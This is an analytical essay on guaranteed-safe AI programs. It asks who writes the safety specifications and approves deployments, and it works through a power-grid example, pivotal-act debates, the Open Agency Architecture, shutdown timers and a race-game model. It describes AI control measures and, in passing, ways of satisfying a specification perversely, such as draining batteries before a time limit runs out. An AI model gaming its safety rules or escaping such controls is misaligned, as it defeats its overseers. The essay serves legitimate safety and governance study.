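# Who sets the specifications and approves deployments in guaranteed-safe AI programs

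## What a guaranteed-safe AI program has to decide, and the objection it must answer

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to building AI systems that carry a quantitative safety guarantee, which is a numerical bound on how likely the system is to break a written safety rule. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and argued that testing alone cannot support the level of confidence that society already demands of aircraft and nuclear plants. Supporters would release AI one application at a time, and would release each system only if it had a certificate that others can recheck.

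Proponents offer certified deployment as an alternative to plans in which one small group builds a dominant AI first and then uses it to shape what everyone else may do. Critics object that such plans give a few people control over others who never agreed to it. That objection may also apply to certified deployment, because someone still has to write the safety rule and someone has to decide that a system that obeys it may run.

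### A certificate for a power grid

An AI controller for a regional electricity grid serving 10 million people would decide, minute by minute, which generators run, when batteries charge and, if supply falls short, which districts lose power. This application is realistic. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), listed real-time power dispatch as a candidate, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* (2026) still names grid balancing.

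The world model is the mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would contain equations for the flow of power through the lines, failure rates for generators, and models of the weather and of how people use electricity. Engineers can write much of this from physics, but human behaviour is harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can include a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. The proof must then hold for every behaviour in the set.

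The safety specification is the mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and with what probability. It has to refer to the world and not just to the controller's outputs, because a command to open a circuit breaker may be harmless or lethal depending on who the line supplies.

The verifier checks whether the controller meets the specification relative to the world model, and the certificate is the evidence it checks. Finding that evidence can be extremely hard but checking it should be easy, so supporters would leave the search to powerful AI systems that nobody needs to trust. One type of certificate on Dalrymple's list of candidates is the supermartingale certificate, which in its simplest form assigns a score to every possible state of the grid. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the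 next while the controller runs. If every permitted starting state scores 0.0001 or less, the chance of ever reaching a forbidden state is at most 0.0001. An AI system might need months to find such a score, but the verifier only has to confirm those properties, and a regulator or a rival company can repeat the check.

### One rule, in symbols and in words

Dalrymple's thesis gives an example of what a specification might look like:

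E_{ω∼Ω} [ ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one way the unknowns could turn out (a storm on Tuesday, a failed generator), and Ω is the probability distribution over these outcomes. The first WorldModel term is the history that follows when the AI controller occupies slot S, and the second is the history that follows from the same unknowns when the AI does nothing. V is the set of people. The expression in brackets is 1 if at least one person is harmed in the first history but not in the second, and 0 otherwise, so its average E is a probability. Under this specification, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

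The formula is an illustration, not a proposed standard for real grids, but it shows how much the people who write a specification decide.

A guaranteed-safe AI program has to decide what counts as harm. A two-hour power cut is a nuisance to most households but an emergency for someone on a home ventilator. Dalrymple's later revision of the thesis changes the example predicate from "Harmed" to "Injured", which is narrower in ordinary usage. A family that spends two winter days without heating has been harmed but perhaps not injured.

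V presumably includes the grid's customers. It may or may not include repair crews, people across a border whose own grid connects to this one, or residents beside a gas plant that the new controller runs more often. If V leaves them out, the proof can be perfect no matter how much damage they suffer.

What the rule allows depends heavily on what "do nothing" means. Read literally, it means that nobody balances the grid, which would collapse within minutes. Most people whom a bad controller might hurt would then have been harmed anyway, so the rule excuses nearly everything. If "do nothing" instead means that today's human control room carries on, the controller must spare practically everyone the operators would have spared, and saving other people does not offset the harm it causes. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a storm that would kill 50 people in the north under human control.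 The AI reroutes power and saves all 50, but the rerouting kills one person in the south. The rule counts a violation with probability 1 in 1,000 and rejects the controller. Some people would find that verdict absurd, while others would find it right because nobody in the south agreed to the trade.

The threshold means little without a time horizon, which the formula does not include. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per day, independent from day to day, comes to about 3.6% over a year and about two in three over thirty years. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for the whole thirty years would be roughly 11,000 times stricter. Dalrymple and colleagues favour the option of short horizons because they make verification easier, which also gives a developer a reason to prefer them. A comment on the Alignment Forum's page for *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raised the related worry that a time-bounded rule gives no assurance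 about what happens afterwards. For example, a controller could meet today's specification by draining every battery before midnight, leaving no stored power for tomorrow.

The last choice is which worlds the guarantee must cover. Averaging over Ω gives rare disasters little weight. If a freak winter has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the controller is certain to kill someone in it, that winter adds only a tenth of the permitted risk. Elsewhere in the same thesis, Dalrymple uses a stricter form, in which the bound must hold separately for every starting condition in a chosen family. The controller fails this test if the family includes the freak winter, but if the family excludes it, the proof doesn't cover that winter at all. Sabotage can also be included or excluded, and on this the revised thesis does make a choice, directing the programme's specifications mainly at harm that arises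 within the system itself.

### Two reasonable rules that disagree

Suppose the controller puts each of the 10 million people at an independent risk of one in a billion. The chance that at least one person is harmed is then 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000,000, or about 1%. That is a hundred times the limit in Dalrymple's example, so the controller fails. If the rule instead capped each individual's risk at 1 in 100 million, the same controller would pass, with a risk one-tenth of the limit.

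Other controllers get the opposite result, as a few invented cases show.

| Controller | Chance that anyone comes to harm | Highest risk to one person | Expected number harmed | "Anyone" rule (below 1 in 10,000) | Per-person rule (below 1 in 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent one-in-a-billion risk to each of 10 million people | about 1% | 1 in a billion | 0.01 | fails | passes |
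| One repair worker at a risk of 1 in 20,000, nobody else at risk | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.00005 | passes | fails |
| A 1-in-20,000 chance of an event that harms all 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | passes | fails |
| A one-in-a-billion chance of an event that harms all 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.01 | passes | passes |

Mathematics cannot settle which rule to use. The "anyone" rule counts one casualty and ten million casualties as the same event, which is why the third controller passes. It also becomes stricter as the population grows. If individual risks are equal and independent, each must stay below about 1 in 100 billion in a region of 10 million people, but can reach almost one in a million in a village of 100. The per-person rule sets the same limit in both places, but would allow around 80 casualties if applied to eight billion people. Dalrymple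 and colleagues mention a third option, a societal risk curve, which limits how many events per year may occur at each level of severity. This would rule out the third controller if the limit for the most severe events were strict enough.

Specifying less is one way to reduce the number of contested choices. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) proposed giving up on specifying "value" and specifying only the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps with a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water. This helps because people who disagree about the good life can often agree on what counts as a disaster, but it does not remove the problem. The Alignment Forum commenter doubted that a limit on catastrophes would rule out bad outcomes, since many ways to stay under the limit could be highly undesirable by standards that the specification omits. For example, a grid might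 never fail because it serves only the districts that are easy to serve.

### Where the decisions fall

A person or institution has to make each of these choices, as well as several decisions after the proof. The grid controller involves six decision points.

1. Writing the specification. This fixes what harm means, whom the rule protects, what the controller's record is compared with and over what period.
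2. Accepting the world model. Someone must declare the model good enough to rely on, and small doubts add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula: if the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and hourly steps for a year, that leaves nearly a 0.9% chance that the proof does not apply, almost ninety times the 1-in-10,000 limit.
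3. Setting the threshold. Engineers can report what a limit of 1 in 10,000 costs compared with 1 in 100,000. How much risk the region should bear is not an engineering result.
4. Approving. A valid certificate settles whether the controller obeys the rule inside the model. An approving body has to judge whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk, and whether this grid should have such a controller at all.
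5. Amending. Dalrymple's plan keeps world models and specifications under version control, with humans auditing every change. A one-line change to the definition of "Harmed" alters what the next certificate is worth without altering a single step of the checking procedure.
6. Withdrawing. Nobody can simply switch off the controller of a live grid, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that can bring a system to a safe state. Someone has to hold the authority to trigger it.

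*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says little about who should make these decisions. Under its definition, the specification encodes "societal risk criteria", which should "ideally" be determined by collective deliberation. The definition does not require that deliberation, so a developer could make all six decisions alone and still hold a valid certificate.

### The objection to single-team plans

The dispute about who may take decisions of this size is older than the term "guaranteed-safe AI". In 2022 it concerned the "pivotal act", a single large intervention that moves humanity off a dangerous path. The usual example was a team building the first artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better), and using it to destroy everyone else's AI chips. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the leading project would have to act quickly. Because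 chips are everywhere and know-how spreads, five other projects would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. He also held that no weak or gentle use of AI would stop them.

Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) laid out the case for a pivotal act. Its first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. Its second is that if the first group succeeds and allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably fail. It concludes that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted the premises, except that he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". He rejected the conclusion because the group need not stop the other projects itself. He argued that well before it has AGI, the group will have lesser capabilities that are surprising enough to show to influential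 outsiders, who can then help to regulate.

Much of Critch's argument concerns the harm that a lab's plan to attack its competitors does before anyone acts on it. The lab must hire people who can live with the plan, and such people cooperate badly with other institutions and, as the team grows, with each other. Staff who leave reveal the plan. Competitors then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and they race harder. Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet, but he objected to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

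Most of the pushback concerned feasibility. One reader replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. In the LessWrong thread under *Pivotal Act Intentions*, another complained that Critch had not even tried to show that acting alone would be harder than getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that nobody can assess the act apart from the intentions leading up to it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) supports him on one point. It describes AI executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, which is evidence that developers would accept outside limits. It is much weaker evidence that governments can agree on those limits in time, which was the sceptics' main doubt.

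Besides the concerns about fear, racing and recklessness, there is a blunter objection about power itself. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares reported that people often asked him whether a small subset of humanity should really get so much control. He agreed that it would be wrong for a few people to decide directly how the future goes. But he saw no competent worldwide collaboration to hand the problem to, and he expected design by committee to go badly. He argued that whoever is in position should end the immediate danger, then pass the larger questions to some healthy process without locking in anyone's present values, including their own.

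This seems sincere, and it narrows the objection, since a team that only stops a disaster takes less power than one that redesigns society. But the handover depends on the team keeping its word when nobody outside could force it to. Soares is confident largely because of the character of alignment researchers, who he says take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. People who had no part in choosing those researchers have little reason to find that sufficient.

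Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), distinguished an outcome from the process that produces it. He imagined an "AI immune system" consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that disable any equipment apparently running rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a pivotal process if many states and companies each built and installed a part. The process would be slower to coordinate but safer and less threatening. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence would be used against countries that refused. He argued that plans sound less frightening when the people proposing them leave them vague.

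He had a point, and it also applies to certification. Having many builders does not determine who controls a system afterwards. A hundred companies could build certified AI systems while a single office writes the specification they must all meet.

### Legitimacy, and how to test for it

One reader of Critch's first post objected to his use of the word "legitimate" for global regulation. The reader gave the example of a COVID test during the pandemic. Someone might have complained that the test did not work, that the regulator had not approved it, or that a boss would not let the company build it, and calling the test "not legitimate" fails to distinguish these complaints. Critch agreed and changed his wording to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

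The word "legitimacy" is still useful if it has one meaning. Here it means a body's right to make binding decisions for the people affected. This right is different from both competence and control. Grid engineers may know exactly what a safe frequency range is, and whoever operates the switches can cut off a town, but neither ability gives them the right to decide which town loses power first. A legitimate body can still write a foolish specification. Four questions help to establish whether a body has legitimacy.

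The team that carries out a pivotal act authorises itself. The body that approves a grid controller might get its authority from a legislature, the grid's owner or the company that sells the controller, and the certificate would look the same in all three cases.

A guaranteed-safe AI program has to decide whom the people setting its specifications represent. The set V in Dalrymple's formula lists the people the rule protects, but being protected does not give them a say in the rule. Dalrymple warns that a recipe for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications carries a substantial risk if those specifications do not reflect all affected stakeholders.

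Certification makes a decision easier to contest than a secret plan would. Dalrymple and colleagues point to other safety-critical industries, where developers must state every assumption behind their safety case and the regulator, or society at large, can challenge the ones it finds unacceptable. A resident who thinks the "do nothing" baseline is rigged can find it in the specification if the specification is public, but a right to contest it also requires someone with a duty to respond.

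A program must also decide who can revoke approval. After a completed pivotal act, nobody can, unless the team chooses to give up its power. With staged deployment, the answer depends partly on how long permission lasts. If the controller's permission has no end date, opponents must persuade someone to act against a system on which 10 million people already depend. If it lapses every year unless the controller passes verification again, supporters must make their case each time. Even then, permission can be revoked in practice only if the grid can run without the controller.

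## The case that staged, certified deployment spreads power

Supporters of certified deployment think they can answer the objection that it concentrates power by dividing the work. Some people would describe the world, others would state what they want from an AI system, and a third group would check the system and decide whether it may run. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, published the first outline of such a plan in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The name comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which argues against merging planning, decisions, task performance and auditing into one opaque process.

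*Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, explains the plan in plainer terms and describes the result as closer to an international organisation than to a single agent. The 2022 post was a rough draft, and Dalrymple later added a note that his ARIA thesis had largely replaced it. The post is still the best place to see how the supporters want to divide the decisions.

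### From a world model to a running system

The plan begins with representatives of the people affected agreeing on an agenda of principles and outcomes they are willing to negotiate about. AI services then draft the world model from scientific papers and data, and human experts review each piece much as programmers review code. Version-control software records every edit, who approved it, and where reviewers defer to one another or agree to disagree. Dalrymple agreed with Kolly and Segerie that this would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, though he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

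Other AI services, which davidad calls elicitors, help stakeholders put their demands into the formal language of the world model. Some search for futures that meet every demand made so far but that people would strongly dislike. If the stakeholders of a power grid had limited only the total number of power cuts, an elicitor might show them a year in which one poor district suffers every cut. The stakeholders could then add a demand before anyone builds the controller.

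Developers next train candidate policies, which are rules for choosing actions, inside the world model. A verifier puts bounds on how well each policy meets the demands. A program called a bargaining solver works out what each stakeholder gains from each policy. It then selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other candidate would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

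More than one policy can be Pareto-optimal. Suppose two regions, North and South, share a grid and can choose among three policies. Policy A gains North 9 points and South 1, policy B gains each of them 4, and policy C gains each of them 3. The solver rejects C because both regions prefer B, but A and B are both Pareto-optimal. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for choosing between them, multiplies the regions' gains and picks B, since 4 × 4 = 16 and 9 × 1 = 9. If North has three times South's bargaining weight, the rule cubes North's gain and picks A, since 9³ × 1 = 729 and 4³ × 4 = 256. The 2022 post doesn't settle which rule or weights to use.

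Stakeholders then review the selected policy. They receive reports on what it would do and on what would happen without it, and they decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote. If they approve, a top-level policy starts running. It makes decisions at a high level of abstraction and hands the detailed work to narrower systems with short deadlines.

All this rests on four hypotheses:

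- A world model can be accurate enough to rely on while humans still understand it.
- A list of demands that humans can understand is enough to make an existential catastrophe unlikely.
- Verifiers can prove useful bounds for highly capable AI.
- Training can produce systems that work towards a deadline and lock nothing in after it.

davidad expected that if any of these was false, the failure would show up before deployment, so the project would flop without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for the hypothesis about verifiers, because a team that cannot find a proof has nothing to deploy. It is less convincing for the list of demands. If the list omits something important, the proof still goes through, and the stakeholders may only notice the gap once the system is running.

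The 2022 plan also differs from staged, certified deployment in that a single top-level policy would act for the whole world to end the "acute risk period", the years in which someone could still build a catastrophic AI. Kolly and Segerie call this task a pivotal process, and mention "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot as methods the stakeholders might choose. One system would carry out the choice made by many people. *Gaia Network* (2023), a sympathetic counterproposal, would replace the single world model with many competing local ones. One of its complaints was that the plan left unclear who would train and deploy the lower-level systems, what legal status those systems would have, and whether the plan implied a planned economy.

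By 2024 Dalrymple had moved to proposing a separate system for each application. Each would pass through a gatekeeper, the technical workflow that lets an AI system act only if it has a valid certificate. This limits how much power any one approval grants, because approving a grid controller does not approve any system for hospitals or armies.

### Bounded tasks leave most values alone

A team that wants its AI to pursue human values has to decide which values, and it decides for everyone. davidad wanted to avoid this, so he proposed a formal property that limits some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He explicitly did not aim for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. He compared his proposal to law, which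 has reduced bad conduct by defining it in increasingly formal terms.

Kolly and Segerie repeat Dalrymple's example of loud music. Keeping the volume below 80 decibels protects people's hearing, and nobody needs to understand music to enforce the limit. Dalrymple hoped to write many such limits as protections for boundaries, including the one between a person's body and the outside world. A boundary rule could cover deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. He accepted that limitation because a rule of this kind requires very little ethics.

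Dalrymple and colleagues add a technical reason for modest specifications. They want each specification to have a maximum level of satisfaction, so that a system can meet it completely and gains nothing by going further. Their examples of suitable tasks include translating software from one programming language to another and screening DNA orders for sequences that could produce pathogens. People with very different ideas of a good society could approve either task.

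However, their list also includes an AI that designs geoengineering to stabilise the climate. The goal is bounded, but every country would live with the resulting temperatures and rainfall, and countries disagree about what those should be. Narrow specifications therefore spread power best when a system mostly affects the people who chose it.

### A written risk limit gives people something to deliberate about

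*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends collective deliberation about risk criteria but does not require it. Dalrymple and colleagues think formal specifications make such deliberation easier. The public can debate whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm is too high much more easily than it can debate the billions of numbers inside a neural network.

They also expect AI to help, for example by generating cases in which two candidate specifications lead to different verdicts. A citizens' panel could then judge the cases instead of the formulas. Its members could form a view on the storm that sets 50 lives in the north against one in the south without reading any probability theory.

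Dalrymple's thesis set out a plan for a "sociotechnical gate", at which diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether to allow every new deployment. Dalrymple has since become technical advisor to a programme that now concentrates on mathematical tools and cybersecurity.

In an annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, Dalrymple had already written that imposing the architecture is not enough, and that someone also has to say which stakeholders have high bargaining power. He mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. Kolly and Segerie listed harder candidates, such as religions, companies and future generations, and asked how anyone would weight them or measure their gains and losses. The answer matters a great deal, since in the case of North and South, changing the weights alone cut South's gain from 4 points to 1.

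### Rivals can check the same certificate

Two governments that distrust each other can still agree on whether a proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so each government could write its own checker and have its own engineers read every line.

A government may also refuse to show its system to a rival. In his thesis, Dalrymple suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government could then show that its controller meets an agreed specification while keeping the controller secret. These proofs require substantial computation, though he described the amount as declining. He wanted the checking tools to be open source because he saw them as the basis of a "global assurance mechanism", through which many parties could confirm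 that each other's AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which states could ratify partly because each could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military purposes.

This is probably the supporters' best argument, since it does not rely on anyone's good character. With a shared certificate, even a hostile outsider can reach the same conclusion as the developer, whereas under a single-team plan outsiders have to trust the team to use its AI as promised.

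The check covers only the system named in the certificate, though, and a rival will also worry about an uncertified system in another data centre. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (2026), Ammann lists secure hardware, tamper-evident sensors and verifiable computation among the things that still need to be built before such agreements can hold. Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple's on the 2024 paper, presents these agreements as a way to avoid "unilateral domination".

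### Permission can run out

A completed pivotal act is hard to undo. Kolly and Segerie describe two ways the Open Agency Architecture would let people change their minds. People can delete the top-level policy and repeat the earlier stages, which is mainly useful when the system malfunctions. The system can also have a deadline. Its training reward turns negative if it runs past a set time, so it learns to enter a safe shutdown state before then.

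They call this a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button, because the system stops unless its supporters win a new approval.

The protection a timer gives depends on its length. Kolly and Segerie suggest about a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow systems under it. In davidad's original post, the founding coalition sets the timer at "some number of decades", to leave time for research on a more ambitious form of alignment. Over thirty years, a one-week timer would give stakeholders more than 1,500 chances to refuse renewal, while a thirty-year timer would give them one, at the end. People outside the founding coalition would have no say in the timer's length.

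### Nobody has to win first

Much of the urgency behind single-team plans comes from the fear that another team will succeed first. Supporters of staged deployment hope to weaken this motive by making cooperation bring benefits early. Dalrymple wanted his programme to end with a demonstration in at least one field, such as grid balancing or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple and colleagues add that partial successes would be useful even if the ambitious work fails. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips with a remote off switch.

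They also expect costs to fall. A developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system, but much of the work on specifications and proof methods carries over to the next one. They present this as a reason for developers not to cut corners. This reuse might also help smaller developers enter the market, if the large ones share what they have built.

In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, Dalrymple also guessed that different AI labs are good at different parts of the plan, so many companies and countries could each contribute a part, as with the International Space Station. Building a single AI system, by contrast, suits something more like the Manhattan Project.

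Kolly and Segerie thought that joining would require the major labs to stop developing larger models for at least a year. One reviewer of their post doubted that anyone could prove a robot factory safe with these methods, and considered that close to the minimum that useful AI has to do. If the reviewer is right, participants would give up most of AI's value while they wait. Dalrymple used a small mathematical model to try to answer whether they would still have an incentive to cooperate.

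### The two-player game

In an appendix to his thesis, Dalrymple imagines two players racing to develop AI. Each chooses between mainstream AI and a "safe design", which uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Winning a mainstream race without an accident is worth 1. An accident is worth 0 to both players, whoever wins. He then makes these assumptions:

| Quantity | Value |
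|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | 50% |
| Chance of an accident with a safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance of winning if both players choose the same design | 50% |
| Chance that a safe player beats a mainstream player | 5% |
| What the loser of a mainstream race keeps, relative to the winner | 10% |
| What the loser of a safe race keeps, relative to the winner | at least 99% |
| Years of restriction to safe designs | 10 |
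| Share of AI's economic value available in those years | 16.9% |
| Annual discount rate | 5.33% |

The last three rows determine how much value players give up by choosing a safe design. At a discount rate of 5.33%, the US federal funds rate when Dalrymple wrote, the time after the first ten years accounts for 1/1.0533¹⁰, or about 59.5%, of all discounted value. Players on the safe path receive all of that plus 16.9% of the other 40.5%. They end up with about 66.3% of the total, so they give up about a third.

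The four payoffs follow:

- Both safe: 0.994 × 0.663 × (1 + 0.99)/2 ≈ 0.66
- Both mainstream: 0.5 × (1 + 0.10)/2 ≈ 0.28
- Mainstream against a safe player: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 ≈ 0.51
- Safe against a mainstream player: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08

| Own choice | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
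| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player can gain by changing course alone. When both players use safe designs, one who switches to mainstream AI drops from 0.66 to 0.51. When both use mainstream AI, one who switches to a safe design drops from 0.28 to 0.08. Both outcomes are stable, so the players can get stuck with mainstream AI even though both prefer the outcome where they use safe designs. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

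Dalrymple's formulas and parameters also imply that a player should choose the safe design only if it sees at least a 57% chance that the other will do the same, although he did not report this figure. Certificates that rivals can check would help by making the other side's promise more believable.

Early benefits also extend how long a restriction can last before mutual safety becomes unstable, but only by a few years. If the restricted years produced no value, mutual safety would remain stable for a restriction of up to about 13 years. With 16.9% of AI's value available during those years, the limit rises to about 17 years. The thesis's targets are a restriction of less than 15 years and more than 5% of the value. At exactly 5%, the limit is about 14 years. These limits are also recalculations, not Dalrymple's own results.

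The game is much more sensitive to the danger of mainstream AI. Dalrymple chose the 50% accident risk as the least confident value by a mathematical criterion, rather than estimating it from evidence. With his other parameters unchanged, mutual safety is stable only if the risk is above about 34%. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a January 2026 discussion between Vals and Dalrymple (davidad), covers how his views had changed. He put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considered unacceptable, and saw little hope in international governance, which he had strongly favoured in 2023. His estimate may not measure exactly what the game calls an accident, but at a risk of 8%, a player facing a safe rival would get about 0.91 from mainstream AI and 0.66 from staying safe.

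### What if the loser keeps less?

The important row for the power-concentration objection is the one in which the loser of a safe race gets at least 99% of what the winner gets. Dalrymple justifies it by saying that a safe design "in our vision/definition" would be multilateralist, which makes sharing part of what "safe design" means. But no certificate requires sharing, so a company could prove that its factory planner harms nobody and still keep all the profits.

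He did not test lower shares, but their effects can be calculated from his formulas. If the loser keeps a share s of the winner's value, mutual safety yields 0.330 × (1 + s), and switching to mainstream AI against a safe rival yields 0.475 + 0.033 × s. The two are equal when s is about 0.49. The table shows the results, with Dalrymple's other parameters unchanged.

| Loser's share after a safe race | Payoff if both are safe | Payoff from switching alone | Is mutual safety stable? | Trust needed to choose safe |
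|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.66 | 0.51 | yes | 57% |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.50 | yes | 72% |
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.491 | barely | 98% |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.48 | no | impossible |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.48 | no | impossible |

Below about 49%, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would do better if both were safe, but each does better with mainstream AI whatever the other does, so trusting the other to be safe no longer helps. In the example of North and South, Policy A gave South one-ninth (11%) of North's gain. A coalition that bargained with similar weights would be well below the 49% threshold.

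The model therefore shows that cooperation can be stable if the players share power, or at least its proceeds, but not that certified deployment makes them share. Ammann acknowledges a similar gap in her own version of the case. She expects AI to make bargaining much easier, but notes that bargaining alone does not make the division fair, since gains typically depend on what each party started with. In her example, Alice starts with 2 units, Bob starts with 1, and both double every year. Ammann suggests that Bob might accept this because he always has what Alice had a year earlier. But he also always has half as much as she does, and a half share would leave mutual safety in Dalrymple's game only barely stable.

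The 49% threshold depends on the players' impatience. At a discount rate of 1%, which Dalrymple used in a separate test, ten years of restriction matter little compared with avoiding an accident. Mutual safety then stays stable until the loser's share falls to about 4%. This makes safety easier to sustain but weakens the claim that staged deployment spreads power, because two patient players could keep to the safe path even if the winner ended up with 25 times as much as the loser.

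Even a 99% share would not show that power is spread, because the game measures value, not control. A winner could pay the loser a generous income and still make every decision itself. The game also has only two players. If they were two governments that divided everything equally between them, this would count as nearly perfect sharing in the model, whatever happened to people in other countries.

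## The case that certification moves power to those who write and apply the specification

Critics start from the difference between sharing in AI's benefits and having a say in how it runs. Their main philosophical sources, Seth Lazar and Iason Gabriel, wrote about AI and political authority in general, so applying those arguments to certificates extends Lazar and Gabriel's work.

### What a proof of safety leaves open

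*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) treats power as a one-way relation, in which one agent can significantly affect another's interests, options and beliefs but not vice versa. Such power matters more when its effects are more severe, reach further into a person's life, or fall on more people. One of Lazar's examples is the company behind COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An individual could once influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The company's chief executive can now do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another, and whoever writes a safety specification makes the same kind of choice.

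Lazar argues that people have grounds to object to such power even when its holder uses it well, because it limits their freedom, ranks some people above others and lets its holder make decisions that people should make together. The power can overcome this objection if it meets three standards together: what it is for, how its holder exercises it, and who holds it. He thinks people who work on making language models "safe" or "aligned" tend to write as if meeting the first standard were enough.

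Lazar's clearest case is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tracing apps could work properly only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support manual tracing. Lazar objects that two companies, rather than the health authorities of democratic countries, weighed privacy against public health. He sets aside whether they weighed them correctly.

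By these standards, a certified grid controller does well on "what". It also does better than most AI on "how", since a written rule treats like cases alike and people can read it, but the controller does nothing about "who".

Lazar allows that enough good might override the objection without resolving it. A supporter of certification could therefore argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies letting a few experts write the rules. But a team planning a pivotal act can argue the same, so a supporter who relies on this reply loses the power-based reason to prefer certification to the single-team plan.

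Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from moral disagreement. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, reasonable people would still reject it, and evidence and argument alone could not persuade them. Building the theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination. He would look instead for principles that people can endorse for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". Human rights are one candidate, but the widely supported rights against being harmed give little guidance on what to prioritise. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

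Dalrymple's proposal to specify only the absence of catastrophe is at the well-supported end of that range, which is a point in its favour. Gabriel also warns that agreement on a word like "fairness" can hide disagreement about what it requires. A formal specification makes such disagreement harder to hide because it must define every term, so fewer people will probably agree to it.

Unless someone arranges otherwise, the companies that develop AI may also write its rules. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey of 84 AI ethics documents, in which the largest share came from private industry and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little representation. According to the essay *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that governments cannot turn public values into technical requirements fast enough, and that an industry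 that regulates itself does not answer to the public. Formal specifications probably make the first problem worse, since few civil servants can write them, and a regulator with a deadline and no draft of its own will be tempted to adopt the developer's.

### Provable obedience to a bad specification

Gabriel describes a "simple thesis", held by some AI researchers, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. He doubts it because the way people build AI may affect which values it can take on. For example, reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward, fits moral theories about maximising good outcomes more easily than theories about rights.

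The verifier in a guaranteed-safe AI program works the same way whatever the specification contains. A government could require that the probability of a crowd of more than 50 people staying together in the capital for more than ten minutes be below 1 in 10,000, and have AI systems enforce this with drones, road barriers and the phone network. The proof that the systems meet this requirement would use the same mathematics as a safety proof for a power grid.

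Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Suppose a plot needs 300 officers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 5%. If an AI system does the officers' work and is certified to fail to carry out at most one in 10,000 orders, refusal is practically no longer an obstacle.

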